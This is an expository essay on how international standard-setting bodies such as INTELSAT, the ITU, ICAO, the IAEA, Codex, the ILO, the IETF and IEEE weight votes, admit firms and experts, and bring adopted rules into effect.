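The purest example of votes weighted by money is INTELSAT, an intergovernmental organization founded in 1964 that owned and ran a global communications satellite system. *The ORBIT Act*, the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on INTELSAT's privatization, includes testimony that the United States and 84 other countries helped create INTELSAT and Inmarsat, its counterpart for ships, and that state-owned bodies represented nearly all of the members. These bodies were mostly national telephone monopolies, which were also INTELSAT's customers.

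Each Intelsat member invested in the satellite system roughly in proportion to its use. Its vote on the Board of Governors equalled the part of its investment share that came from public telecommunications traffic, according to the text of the agreement published by JAXA, Japan's space agency. Shares changed with traffic, and that of Comsat, the American member, fell from about 61 per cent at the start to around a fifth by the late 1990s as more countries joined and used the satellites. The IAEA has tried for decades to make a similar adjustment to its Board, without success.

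The permanent agreement of 1973 limited what a dominant investor could do with its votes. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the total. An important decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the weighted votes, or all the governors except three, regardless of weight. Without the second route, a governor with 40 per cent could have blocked any important decision, since the others would have had only 60 per cent between them. Governments also met in a separate assembly, where each had one vote.

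The design ended because the market changed. Sharing the cost of one satellite system made sense when hardly anyone else could build one. By the 1990s private operators were competing with INTELSAT, and they complained that its owners also controlled access to many national markets. In testimony to the US Congress, its audit office, GAO, linked the push for privatization to this competition. The ORBIT Act, passed in 2000, called for full privatization (GAO, *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act*, 2004). INTELSAT completed privatization in July 2001 (Musey, *Dollars And Sense*, 2002), and investment shares became shares in an ordinary company.

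Nothing in this history suggests that weighted votes had stopped producing decisions. They suited a business that spent its members' money, because each member bore costs roughly in proportion to its traffic. A body that writes rules has no comparable way to divide costs among its members, and a bad safety standard may harm people who have invested nothing.

### Who should have more votes

The best argument for weighted votes is that the largest participants can leave. A mobile phone standard is of little use if the main manufacturers ignore it. These manufacturers also pay the most, send the most engineers and own much of the technology. If fifty small members could regularly outvote them, they would have good reason to write their specifications elsewhere. Large countries in CEN would likewise be unlikely to accept a duty to withdraw national standards if each member had one vote.

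3GPP's largest firms stay although no rule gives them extra votes for their size. This is partly because a firm can join through several affiliates, each with its own vote, and partly because 3GPP in practice decides by consensus, where a firm's engineers and patents matter more than its votes. Formal weights may therefore be less necessary for keeping large firms in a standards body than those firms would claim.

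The usual objection to weighted votes is that those a rule is meant to restrain can outvote those it is meant to protect. Turnover measures what a firm stands to lose from a rule, but there is no comparable figure for what a phone user stands to lose from poor security. A consumer association in ETSI therefore gets 3 votes and a large manufacturer gets 29. Population weights avoid this bias in principle, but the votes go to national bodies, where industry is usually well represented.

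The effect of weighting votes by turnover depends on the kind of rule. When a standard lets devices work together, network operators buy from manufacturers and manufacturers compete with each other, so their interests differ and a threshold of 71 per cent is hard to reach without broad agreement. When a rule protects outsiders at the industry's expense, the firms are likely to be on the same side, and a few of them can block it. ETSI's rules already reflect this distinction to some extent. Firms' votes decide its own voluntary standards, while countries vote on European Standards, including those that support EU law.

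## Firms as members: the ITU and the alternatives

The ITU, like ETSI, gives firms a say over some texts and not others, and at the ITU this depends on the subject. Firms and governments settle the wording of ordinary technical texts together, with governments making the final decision only if a dispute persists. Governments alone decide on texts that have consequences for regulation.

### Who can join

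Only member states vote in the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference and its Council. Other organizations can join in one of three classes if their home country's telecommunications authority approves, according to *Comparative analysis* (2024), which the International Coffee Organization wrote while preparing to admit firms itself. The table covers the ITU's standards sector, with member numbers from the ITU (2025), fees from its current price list, and rights from its *Membership categories*.

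| Class | Members, May 2025 | Yearly fee in Swiss francs | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector Member | 266 | 31,800, or 3,975 for some newcomers from poor countries | Joins every study group, can chair one, shares in final decisions |
| Associate | 228 | 10,600, or 3,975 for small firms and 1,987.50 for small firms in developing countries | Joins one study group, can draft and comment, has no part in final decisions |
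| Academia | 178, across all sectors | 3,975, or 1,987.50 in developing countries | Joins every study group, can lead a working party, has no part in final decisions |

The low Sector Member fee is for organizations that are new to the sector and come from countries with an annual income per head below $2,000. A Brazilian firm therefore pays as much as a German one. Subsidiaries of multinationals based in rich countries do not qualify for the low fee. Seventy-seven Associates pay a small-firm rate, which is open to firms with fewer than 250 employees, revenue below 15 million francs and confirmation from their home government that they are small.

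The ITU exaggerates slightly when it describes itself as the only UN agency open to private members. The UN's tourism organization also has affiliate members, including businesses, that pay €2,700 a year and vote in their own plenary, but not in the General Assembly or the Executive Council. Firms in the ITU have more influence because they help adopt its technical rules.

### Two routes to approval

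The standards sector's assembly meets every four years to set up study groups, of which there are now ten, and decide their procedures. Each study group divides its work into topics, each led by a rapporteur, and editors write the texts. An Associate or a university researcher can be a rapporteur or an editor, but a study group's chair must come from a government or a Sector Member.

How the ITU approves a text depends on its subject. Under the assembly's Resolution 1 (ITU, 2024), texts with "policy or regulatory implications", such as those on tariffs or telephone numbering, go through the Traditional Approval Process, as do texts whose scope is in doubt. Other texts normally go through the Alternative Approval Process, but a study group can move a text from one process to the other if the states and Sector Members present agree. A Recommendation has the same status under both processes.

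The alternative route begins when a study group agrees that a draft is mature. The ITU (2023) set out the steps in a working text of Recommendation A.8, and the ITU (2024) left the process unchanged in the next edition:

1. The director of the standards bureau opens a "last call" of four weeks, during which any member state or Sector Member may comment. If nobody raises anything beyond typing errors, the text becomes a Recommendation.
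2. If there are substantive comments, experts try to resolve them, and the revised text goes out for another three weeks. It passes if nobody comments again. The chair can skip this step if a study group meeting is close.
3. If comments persist, the study group takes up the text at a meeting and looks for agreement that nobody opposes. Failing that, the text still passes unless two or more of the member states present oppose it. Each state is supposed to consult its own Sector Members in the room first.

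A single firm can therefore delay a draft by sending it to a meeting, but it needs two governments to stop the draft there. One government can move the draft to the traditional route by declaring at the meeting that the text has policy or regulatory implications.

On the traditional route, the director announces at least three months before a meeting that the study group intends to approve a text, then asks member states whether the group may consider it. Only states may reply, and the text goes forward if at least 70 per cent of the replies are favourable or if nobody replies. At the meeting, a single opposing state stops the text. A delegation with doubts can ask for four more weeks, abstain, or let the text through with a note of its reservations.

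The ITU introduced the faster, alternative route in 2001. It took comments on the first drafts from 29 January to 28 February, and two standards for telephone exchanges passed with only positive comments, according to Light Reading's *ITU Speeds Standards Process*. Most texts now take this route. At a July 2026 meeting, the study group on signalling and counterfeit devices sent 17 drafts down the alternative route and two down the traditional one, according to the ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting* (2026).

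A third traditional text was due for approval at that meeting. It set requirements for a global registry of mobile phone serial numbers, which would help networks spot counterfeits with copied or invented numbers. The ITU's *Technical requirement and implementation strategy for Global International Mobile Equipment Identity Registry* lists supporters from ten countries, all African or Asian, including India, Nigeria, Indonesia and South Africa. In April the ITU (2026) asked governments to reply by 2 July. After the meeting the ITU (2026) announced that the draft had not received the required support, so more than 30 per cent of the governments that replied must have refused. The high threshold is meant to protect governments from regulation they do not want, but here it stopped a measure that ten countries wanted for their own markets.

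### Who writes the texts

Before any of these votes, participants submit proposals and draft the text, and Chinese organizations have done much of this work in recent years. A survey by Japan's communications ministry (2026) counted 4,033 written contributions to the standards sector in 2025, with joint papers counted once for each country involved. China had 1,891, or 47 per cent, South Korea 525, India 225, the United States 186, Germany 162 and Japan 160. Chinese delegates also held 48 of the 152 lead rapporteur posts and 1,560 of the 2,286 editor posts.

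China Telecom contributed the most papers, about 600, followed by China Unicom with 474 and China Mobile with about 420. Huawei had about 255 and ZTE 223. The Chinese state owns the three telephone companies, so it is often impossible to say whether a paper represents a firm or a government. The distinction is also unclear for South Korea, whose government submitted 261 papers itself, partly by collecting proposals from companies and universities that have not joined the ITU.

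These figures overstate China's control. Several editors often share a text, so there were far more editors than the 1,273 drafts in progress. China's 32 per cent share of lead rapporteurs is probably a better guide to who runs the work. The Americans sent 140 of their 186 papers to the study group on optical and access networks, and do much of their other standards work outside the ITU.

### New IP

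In September 2019 Huawei, together with China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry, proposed that the ITU start work on "New IP". The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules for addressing and routing internet traffic. The sponsors argued that the existing protocol could not support future uses such as holographic calls, which need data to arrive within a guaranteed time, and that the ITU should develop a new design.

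The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open community of engineers that maintains the existing protocol, replied in March 2020 that it saw no evidence that the protocol could not evolve to meet those needs. The proposal included stronger checks on senders' identities and a way for a network to shut off unwanted traffic, and Western governments feared that states would use these features to control their citizens. Huawei denied that the features were meant for this.

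The ITU did not adopt New IP, and its assembly, which the pandemic had delayed until 2022, did not authorize the programme of work the sponsors had asked for. Critics have since found parts of the idea in smaller proposals under other names. Still, the proposal failed once other governments and a rival standards body noticed it, even though it had powerful sponsors and the support of a large share of the ITU's active participants.

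### Surveillance standards

Proposals on surveillance advanced more easily. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, from leaked documents, that ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. The facial-recognition text was still a draft, but the ITU had already adopted standards for "intelligent visual surveillance" and, in June 2019, one for smart street lights, which can carry cameras. Human rights specialists told the newspaper that the drafts went beyond technical specification and came close to recommending policy. They were especially concerned because many governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia base their own rules on ITU standards.

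New IP threatened a protocol that had organized support from engineers and companies, while a standard for street lights has no such group behind it. The people with the strongest reason to object were those the cameras would film, and they had no seat at the ITU. Under the alternative route, a text passes in four weeks if it draws no comment, so silence from people outside the organization has the same effect as agreement.

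### Observers at ICAO and Codex

Most UN bodies admit firms as observers, usually through trade associations. Observers at ICAO include the International Air Transport Association for airlines and separate associations for airports, aircraft manufacturers and pilots. These associations nominate experts to the panels that draft standards, attend meetings of the Air Navigation Commission and comment on drafts. An airline's view reaches ICAO only if the association adopts it after negotiation among competing airlines.

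During drafting, an ICAO observer can persuade a panel just as well as an ITU Sector Member can persuade a study group, but the observer has less power afterwards. If a Sector Member comments during a last call, the ITU has to resolve the comment or send the text for further review, while ICAO's states may ignore an observer's objection.

Codex observers work under similar limits, but companies can also take part through national delegations, to which governments may appoint company employees. In *Cracking the Codex* (1993), Natalie Avery, Martine Drake and Tim Lang counted 662 representatives of industry and 26 of public interest groups at Codex meetings between 1989 and 1991. Nestlé sent more people than most countries did. Those figures are old, and Codex has since admitted more consumer groups, but they suggest that denying firms a vote does not necessarily keep them away. It can also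 make their influence harder to see, since a company scientist on a delegation speaks for a country.

### Firms behind national bodies

A firm that wants to shape an ISO standard normally has to work through its national body. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed firms in the United States and several European countries about how they learn of proposed international standards, how they try to influence them, and whether they succeed.

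European firms tended to hear of proposals earlier and to report more success. Büthe and Mattli explained this by the fit between domestic and international institutions. A European country typically has one national standards body, which is also its ISO member and has established ways for industry to agree on a position. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organizations, and the American National Standards Institute has less authority over them. An American firm may know as much about the technology as a German one and still arrive late, with a position its own industry has not agreed on.

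The comparison with accounting makes the argument more convincing. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body of experts, writes financial reporting rules that many countries apply. American firms did better in that field, where the United States has a single strong standard-setter and Europe traditionally had many different arrangements.

The study offers Americans who complain of Europe's many votes in ISO a different explanation for their losses, which is uncomfortable because the remedy would be domestic. The firms judged their own influence, though, and a firm that hears early about a standard may overrate its effect on the result. All the firms were also American or European, so the surveys cannot show how China's more centralized system performs, although the theory would predict that it does well.

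### Employers and workers at the ILO

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the only UN agency that gives private interests votes equal to those of governments. Each of its 187 member states sends four delegates to the annual conference that adopts labour conventions, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes individually, so an employer delegate may vote against their own government. Governments must nominate the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organizations, and the conference can refuse a delegate whose nomination broke that rule. If a country nominates only one of these two delegates, that delegate may speak but not vote, so a government cannot gain a vote by sending only the side it prefers.

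A convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, governments hold half the votes and also need a third of the other delegates. Governments and either workers or employers together hold three-quarters, enough to adopt a convention even if the remaining group unanimously opposes it.

Employers have also resisted conventions by abstaining. In 2005 a convention on work in fishing received 288 votes in favour and 8 against, with 139 abstentions, many of them from employers. Abstentions do not count towards the conference's quorum, which was 297, so the vote fell one short and the convention failed. The conference adopted a revised version two years later by 437 votes to 2. In 1996 employers had abstained as a group on a convention to protect people who work at home. It passed by 246 votes to 14, with 152 abstentions, but fewer than twenty countries have ratified it. The employers'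 opposition may not be the reason, since many ILO conventions attract few ratifications.

The ILO's formula suits a field with two organized sides whose interests conflict. It would be harder to apply to telecommunications, where phone makers, network operators and users have overlapping interests and no single organization can claim to represent users. Somebody would have to choose the users' delegates, and that choice would matter as much as the vote.

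### Speed, knowledge and capture

Supporters of admitting firms usually argue that firms know the technology and want a result, while critics usually object that firms will write rules to suit themselves, which they call capture. The ITU offers some evidence on both arguments.

The study group on optical and access networks draws heavily on manufacturers and operators from several countries. As of January 2026, none of its 64 drafts had gone 18 months without work. In the group on tariffs and economic policy, where African governments are among the main contributors and firms take little part, 8 of 25 drafts had. Across all ten groups, about 7 per cent had. This fits the claim that firms speed up the work, but the difference in subject could also explain it. Tariffs set countries that pay against countries that collect, and such disputes would be slow whoever attended. Any comparison of the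 two approval routes has the same problem, because easier texts take the faster route.

The evidence on knowledge is stronger. Users have downloaded the optical group's Recommendations nearly six million times since 2018. The Japanese ministry treats downloads as a rough sign of a standard's influence on the market, and suspects that Recommendations with few downloads serve mainly the ITU's own community. If a firm pushes through a self-serving standard, therefore, nobody may use it. This protection against self-serving standards is weakest where governments copy ITU standards into law or purchasing rules without the staff to examine them.

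No firm can force a contested text through the ITU, because two governments can block it on one approval route and a single government can block it on the other. New IP shows that governments will use this power. The ITU is more vulnerable to capture through the many texts that nobody contests. It approved 381 new and revised Recommendations and related texts between July 2024 and May 2025, more than one a day, and few governments can read that many drafts closely. The remedy would be to bring in more participants with a reason to object, but the ITU makes this expensive.

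### Who is missing

The ITU has no membership class for civil society groups. ECNL (2025), a European civic freedoms non-profit, calls the fees very high, if not prohibitive. An advocacy group that joined as an Associate at the standard rate would pay 10,600 francs a year to follow one study group and would have no part in final decisions. The ITU may exempt non-profit regional and international organizations from fees, subject to reciprocity, but this is little help to a national privacy group. A group can join a government's delegation without paying a fee, but only if that government agrees. Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union* rates the ITU "partly open".

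Poor countries have full votes but struggle to use them. Thirty-seven African countries together made about 245 contributions in 2025, slightly fewer than Huawei alone. Only 42 countries sent delegates to the July 2026 meeting on signalling, where a state has to be present to oppose a text. Between July 2024 and May 2025 the ITU recorded 21 absences by study group vice-chairs. Five of these absences were by vice-chairs from Uzbekistan, and none were by vice-chairs from North America, the European Union, China, Japan or South Korea. A government pays very little to hold a vice-chair post but a good deal to send someone to Geneva for a week or two.

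The assembly tried to address this in 2024 with a resolution, *Enhancing participation of Sector Members from developing countries* (ITU, 2024). But the assembly put off changes to Resolution 1 that the African, Asia-Pacific and ex-Soviet regional groups had proposed, and the ITU (2024) expects to return to them in 2028.

Some cheaper measures seem to work. Since the pandemic, many meetings have allowed people to join online, and the Japanese survey reports many participants from developing countries, though it suggests that some may attend mainly to follow developments. The number of rapporteurs from those countries is rising. Several study groups also have regional groups, in which African governments agree on joint papers before the main meeting, so countries with one or two specialists each can submit a proposal they could not have written alone.

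## Experts who sit as individuals

Alongside delegates from governments, national bodies and firms, most technical bodies rely on experts who formally speak only for themselves. The aim is to separate technical judgement from political decisions. Specialists can judge whether traces of a drug in beef could harm anyone without consulting their governments. Governments decide whether to allow the beef, because that decision also involves trade, farming and public taste. If the specialists settle the facts first, delegates have less to argue about, and small countries without their own toxicologists can rely on the answer.

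The bodies differ in who chooses the experts and how binding their conclusions are. Experts also sit as individuals on the UN General Assembly's scientific panel on AI.

| Body | Who nominates | Who appoints | What the experts decide | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Air Navigation Commission | States | ICAO Council | Which draft standards to recommend | ICAO Council |
| IAEA Commission on Safety Standards | States | Director General | Whether a draft is ready to become a standard | Board of Governors or Director General, depending on the text |
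| Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) | Nobody; scientists apply | FAO and WHO | Safe intakes and the residue limits that follow from them | Codex members, by declining to adopt a limit |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group | Nobody; anyone may join | Nobody | The text of a protocol | The IETF's steering group |
| IEEE 802 working group | Nobody | Nobody; attendance earns a vote | The text of a draft standard | A wider ballot, then IEEE's standards board |

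### From an ICAO panel to the Council

A new ICAO standard passes from an expert panel to the Air Navigation Commission and then to the Council. Each panel covers one subject, such as dangerous goods or accident investigation. The Commission reviews a panel's draft before and after states and industry comment on it. It then sends the Council its final recommendation with an impact assessment and an implementation plan, according to Uniting Aviation.

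The Commission handles 17 of the 19 annexes, all except those on security and border formalities. States nominate its members and the Council appoints them for three years. According to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, they act independently in the interest of civil aviation as a whole and do not represent any state or region. The air traffic controllers' federation (IFATCA), an observer, has a liaison officer who follows the Commission's sessions and reports to the federation's members, most recently in the *Report of the Liaison Officer to the ICAO Air Navigation Commission* (2026).

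A panel's verdict is only advice, even on a technical point, and later stages can reach a different answer, as they did over lithium-ion batteries. Tests by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had shown that a burning shipment could overwhelm the fire protection in a cargo hold. Pilots' associations and aircraft manufacturers wanted a ban on carrying the batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft. ICAO's Dangerous Goods Panel declined to recommend one in October 2015, but the Air Navigation Commission took the opposite view in January 2016. The Council adopted the ban a month later, with effect from 1 April.

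By the time a draft reaches the ICAO Council, governments have taken positions on it. In March 2026 the Council of the European Union set the EU's position for the ICAO Council's vote on an amendment to the annex on accident investigation, in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/714*. Any EU state on the ICAO Council would then vote according to that position.

The Air Navigation Commission's seats are less political than the Council's, but they are far from evenly spread. Thirty-two states nominated its nineteen members, because two groups of smaller European countries each put forward a joint candidate. Of the ten states that won Part One seats on the Council in 2025, only Italy has no nominee on the Commission. African states make up more than a quarter of ICAO's members but have two nominees.

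Russia also has a commissioner, whom the Council appointed on 17 November 2025, about seven weeks after the Assembly refused Russia a Council seat. The Council's rules call for a secret ballot unless every member agrees to waive it. But there were nineteen nominations for nineteen places, so the Council suspended that rule and appointed everyone together, according to ICAO's *Council — 236th Session, Fourth Meeting, Summary of Decisions* (2025). A Russian expert therefore helps to review standards on which Russia can't vote. This reduces the drawback of electing the Council, because members can reject a government politically and still keep its technical knowledge.

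The Commission went from 19 to 21 places in June 2026. The only reason given in the protocol that made the change (UK Government, 2022) is a "general desire" among members for a larger Commission. The Council has to fill the new places, and ICAO still listed 19 members on 1 October.

### Nominees with instructions

Independence is hard to maintain when a government picks the expert. The Council appointed the present commissioners for terms running from January 2026 to December 2028. By October 2026 the commissioners listed for Argentina and Brazil had changed. Both may have left for ordinary reasons, such as a new posting, but each was replaced by another nominee of the same government, so the seats seem to belong to the states.

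On the panels, the link to governments can be explicit. Under an order that the FAA (2023) issued to its staff, a group of US government agencies must approve each American panel member, and the member must clear with those agencies any paper that sets out the American position. A checklist in the order advises members to work through issues with other states before the meeting, ask the US Air Navigation Commissioner what ICAO expects, and meet that commissioner at the US Mission when they arrive in Montreal. The commissioner then reviews the panel's draft as a member of the Air Navigation Commission, whose members in principle do not represent states.

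If American experts spoke only for themselves, the United States might oppose in the Council a text that its own expert had helped to write. When the government clears its experts' positions early, any objection comes up while the panel can still deal with it. But this arrangement favours governments with enough staff to prepare positions, and it means that a panel's agreement is partly a bargain between governments.

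Governments also nominate experts and then do not give them time to take part. At the same November meeting, the Council noted that few members of its Cybersecurity Panel were actively engaged and that this was delaying the panel's work.

### The IAEA's regulators

The IAEA makes little claim that its reviewers are independent of governments. Five committees, on nuclear safety, radiation safety, transport, waste and emergency preparedness, review draft safety standards before and after states comment on them. Every member state may nominate a representative to each committee. The IAEA's *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees* says members should consult at home and "present a national view". Governments normally pay their members' costs. Many states do not take part, and the nuclear safety committee had members from 57 countries in its 2021 to 2023 term, according to Gandhi's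 *End of Term Report* (2024).

The Commission on Safety Standards sits above the committees, and its members are senior officials responsible for regulation in their own countries. States nominate them and the Director General appoints them for four years, aiming for a balance of regions and experience. Regulators describe the role in national terms. The Spanish regulator, CSN (2026), reported that one of its commissioners "represents" it there, and its Russian counterpart, Rostechnadzor (2025), described sending a delegation.

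Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference, Commission on Safety Standards*, drafts in the two upper tiers, Safety Fundamentals and Safety Requirements, go to the Board of Governors for approval after the Commission endorses them. Safety Guides need only the Director General's authority. Most of the IAEA's more than 130 safety standards are guides, so the Board never votes on them. In December 2025 the Commission endorsed four drafts, and only one, the regulations for transporting radioactive material, needed the Board's approval.

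Skipping the Board saves time. The IAEA's procedure manual (2020) allows at least three and a half months for the Board stage, including translation into the official languages. The manual's minimum times from the end of states' comments to publication add up to about thirteen and a half months for a requirement and about ten for a guide, which skips the Board. The manual also discourages the Commission from raising new technical points, because the committees should already have settled them. According to Rostechnadzor, the December 2025 meeting supported cutting document review from two rounds to one and halving the review period to 60 days.

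Regulators are useful as experts because they will have to apply the standards they approve. They know which requirements an inspector can check, and they have a reason to adopt at home what they agreed to. But they are poor judges of standards stricter than their own country's rules, since endorsing one amounts to criticizing those rules.

The IAEA gets independent advice from its International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG). The Director General appoints the group's 11 to 18 members. Under the *INSAG Terms of Reference*, they serve in a personal capacity, do not represent their governments and may not send a substitute. The group does not approve standards; national officials make those decisions.

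### The Codex expert committee

JECFA comes closest to the ideal of independent judgement. Scientists apply through open calls, and FAO and WHO choose members for each meeting from their rosters according to its agenda. An external referee reviewed applications for WHO's 2026 to 2030 roster. According to FAO, the two agencies pay experts' attendance costs, so a scientist doesn't need a government's money to take part. Experts declare any interest in the substances under review, and FAO and WHO consider public comments before a meeting. According to Food Safety Magazine, FAO's 2022 call produced a roster of 133 experts from 34 countries, who serve as individuals.

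The committee assesses risk by examining what a substance does, at what dose, and how much of it people are likely to eat. The Codex Commission then decides what to do about the risk, a step Codex calls risk management.

JECFA used neurological effects in people to derive a safe daily intake for zilpaterol, the growth promoter that divided Codex for a decade. According to EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, JECFA set that intake at 0.04 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, or 2.4 micrograms for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. It then proposed limits of 0.5 micrograms per kilogram in beef muscle, 3.3 in kidney and 3.5 in liver. If the meat contained zilpaterol at these limits, that person could eat 4.8 kilograms of beef a day, or nearly 700 grams of liver, before reaching the safe intake. Counting the drug's breakdown products would lower these amounts.

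Part of this calculation is a policy choice, because someone must decide how large a margin to leave below a dose that had an effect. The experts also depend on evidence from others. The drug's sponsor, the company seeking the limits, supplied two studies of how residues decline in cattle, a new method of measuring residues, and, according to FAO, two older studies that it had not provided for JECFA's previous evaluation. The experts' declarations of interest don't make these data independent of the company.

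### What the zilpaterol assessment settled

The assessment settled the science for most governments. According to USDA, members agreed by the Commission's 2021 session that it was robust, and EFSA had confirmed it. In 2022 the chair of the Codex committee on veterinary drug residues said that her committee had no technical work left to do. Yet the Commission did not adopt the limits until 2023, and then only by a vote.

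In the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Informal Consultations on Zilpaterol Hydrochloride* (2022), a letter to members, Steve Wearne and his vice-chairs explained that the disagreement was about risk management and about policy objectives that differ between countries. Some members had suggested using JECFA's assessment in place of a Codex standard, and others had said that a clear assessment should lead to a standard without discussion. The chairs rejected both ideas because each left out the stage at which governments weigh the consequences.

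Codex may consider "other legitimate factors" besides science, but the chairs said in the letter that the objectors' policy aims did not qualify because members had not agreed on them globally. A government that opposed growth promoters on animal welfare grounds could therefore vote against the limit, but its real reason would not count as valid. This rule encourages governments to present disputes about values as disputes about safety.

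Something like this happened at the 2022 session. According to Agri-Pulse, a European consumer organization that made much of the EU's case argued that hormone and antibiotic residues in meat were dangerous, so residues of drugs like zilpaterol must be too. This was a weak argument against an assessment that the EU's own agency had confirmed. The organization also said that European consumers simply dislike growth promoters, which was probably closer to the real objection. American officials replied that Codex exists to ensure food safety and should have kept to that. Their position also included a value judgement, that a safe product should be free to trade whatever importers think of how farmers produced it.

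Letting members give non-scientific reasons openly would make the debates more honest. Exporting countries have grounds to resist this, because the WTO uses Codex texts as a benchmark, so a recognized non-scientific reason might help justify an import ban. According to Leprêtre, the Commission paused work in 2023 on guidance for applying its principles on science and other factors until its chairs had more experience.

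### Rough consensus in the IETF

The IETF has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and participants contribute as individuals, although most have employers with a stake in the result. The IETF does not vote. In 1992 David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, described its method as "rough consensus and running code", where running code means software that already works.

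Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014) explains how a working group reaches rough consensus. The chair looks for objections and asks whether the group has dealt with each one, either by changing its text or by considering the point seriously and explaining why no change is necessary. Once the group has properly answered every objection, it has rough consensus, even if an objector is still unhappy. Participants sometimes hum for or against an option, which gives the chair a sense of the room without a count. Resnick sees humming as a way to start a discussion.

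The number of people on each side matters little under this approach. Resnick argues that a hundred people in favour and five against may fall short of rough consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody has answered. Five people in favour may also prevail over a hundred who turned up only to repeat an objection that the group had already answered. Recruiting participants, as happened before ISO's ballot on Office Open XML, would achieve much less here.

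The chair's judgement of consensus matters a great deal. The IETF limits the risk of misjudgement through how it chooses its leaders. Senior engineers called area directors appoint the chairs, and a nominating committee selects the area directors. The committee's ten voting members come from a random draw among volunteers who take part regularly, with no more than two from the same employer. Anyone who thinks a chair has misjudged the consensus can appeal to the area director, then to the steering group that the area directors form, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board.

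People who lose a decision may have trouble accepting it when there is no vote to count. In 2025 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein complained that chairs had declared consensus to take up a draft on encrypting web traffic when, by his count, about twenty people had supported it and seven had opposed it. The area director rejected the complaint. With a voting threshold, anyone could have checked the result, but here the two sides disagreed about whether the group had answered the objections.

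Rough consensus also depends on objections having technical answers. In 2000 the IETF decided not to consider building wiretapping features into its protocols. Its published reasons were partly technical (such features add complexity and weaken security) and partly legal (wiretapping laws differ between countries). The decision was workable because the IETF could decline the task and leave each government to pursue wiretapping by other means, but a body that must set a limit cannot decline.

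### IEEE 802.20

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also treats participants as individuals, but it counts their votes. Its 802 committee writes the standards for Ethernet and Wi-Fi. An engineer earns a vote in a working group by attending its meetings, and a technical decision needs 75 per cent of the votes, not counting abstentions. If a hundred people vote, a company with 26 employees among them can block any technical decision, and a company with 75 can pass one alone.

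The 802.20 group was writing a standard for mobile broadband. Much of its draft came from proposals by Qualcomm and Kyocera, while Intel backed a competing technology in another IEEE group. Intel and Motorola appealed, saying they had not had enough time to prepare their own proposals, and critics accused the chair of favouring Qualcomm. On 8 June 2006 IEEE's standards board suspended the group until 1 October, citing a lack of transparency, possible dominance and other irregularities. IEEE's rules define dominance as using superior strength or numbers to deny other views fair consideration.

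In September the board approved a plan to reorganize the group, which resumed under a new chair and an oversight committee. In July 2007 the 802 committee's executive also changed the voting to give each organization one vote, however many people it sent. IEEE approved the standard in June 2008, but the technology was never widely adopted, and the group went into hibernation in 2011.

IEEE was admitting that the engineers' individual votes in this group had stopped reflecting individual judgement. The change was also fairly drastic, because engineers could no longer vote against colleagues from the same company, and a company that sent specialists in several parts of the design now benefited only in the discussion.

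Most other 802 groups still vote as individuals and rely on participants to disclose their affiliations. IEEE's rules require them to declare anyone who supports their participation financially or materially, so a consultant has to name the client who pays for the trip. Participants who refuse can lose the right to vote. Voting by organization depends on the same declarations, because a consultant who hides a client would count as a separate organization.

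## How an adopted rule takes effect

Adoption settles a rule's wording, but each organization has further provisions that determine when the rule takes effect, how many objections can still block it, and whether a government can opt out. These provisions can give some states more influence once the vote is over. A state with no seat on the ICAO Council can decline to follow a standard the Council adopted, and a country with a large ship registry has more say over an IMO rule after adoption than during the vote.

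| Body | What adoption takes | What can still stop the rule | What one state can do | What staying out may cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO standard | Two-thirds of the Council | Disapproval by a majority of members | File a difference | Other states may refuse its aircraft and crews |
| IMO, annex to the pollution treaty | Two-thirds of the treaty's parties present and voting | Objection by a third of the parties, or by parties with half the world's tonnage | Declare that it does not accept | Its ships meet the rule in other parties' ports |
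| Codex standard | Consensus or a simple majority | Nothing | Ignore it | A trade dispute |
| IAEA safety standard | The Board's approval, or the Director General's for guides | Nothing | Ignore it, except in projects the IAEA assists | Usually nothing |

### Filing a difference at ICAO

Article 37 of the Chicago Convention commits members to seek the highest practicable uniformity in their aviation rules and gives ICAO the job of adopting standards. Under Article 90 (FCDO, 1953), two-thirds of ICAO's Council must vote for a standard. ICAO then sends it to every member, and it takes effect within three months, or later if the Council allows more time, unless a majority of members register disapproval.

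ICAO's Council has had 40 members since June 2026, so 27 governments can adopt a standard, and 97 would have to write to ICAO to overturn it. No standard is known to have been overturned this way. Organizing 97 governments is hard, and a government that dislikes a standard has an easier remedy in Article 38 of the Convention. Any state that finds it impracticable to comply, or thinks it necessary to have a different rule, notifies ICAO of the difference. When ICAO amends a standard, the state has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then tells all the other members. The state needs nobody's permission and does not have to prove its case. Panama went further when it signed the Convention, recording its understanding that the annexes "constitute recommendations only, and not binding obligations".

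Article 38 alone would make ICAO's standards nearly as voluntary as those of Codex, and Article 33 is the main reason they are not. An aircraft on an international flight needs a certificate of airworthiness from the state that registered it, and its pilots need licences from that state. Other members must recognize these documents, but only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Under Article 39, a certificate or licence that falls short must list every shortcoming. Article 40 bars the aircraft or pilot from international routes unless each state on the way gives permission.

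A country can legally require less training for its airline pilots than ICAO's standard does by filing a difference, and those pilots can then fly at home. But any other country on an international route may turn them away, and one refusal can close the route. Most governments want their airlines to fly abroad, so they have a strong reason to meet the standard. Russia had the same reason to stay in ICAO after it lost its Council seat.

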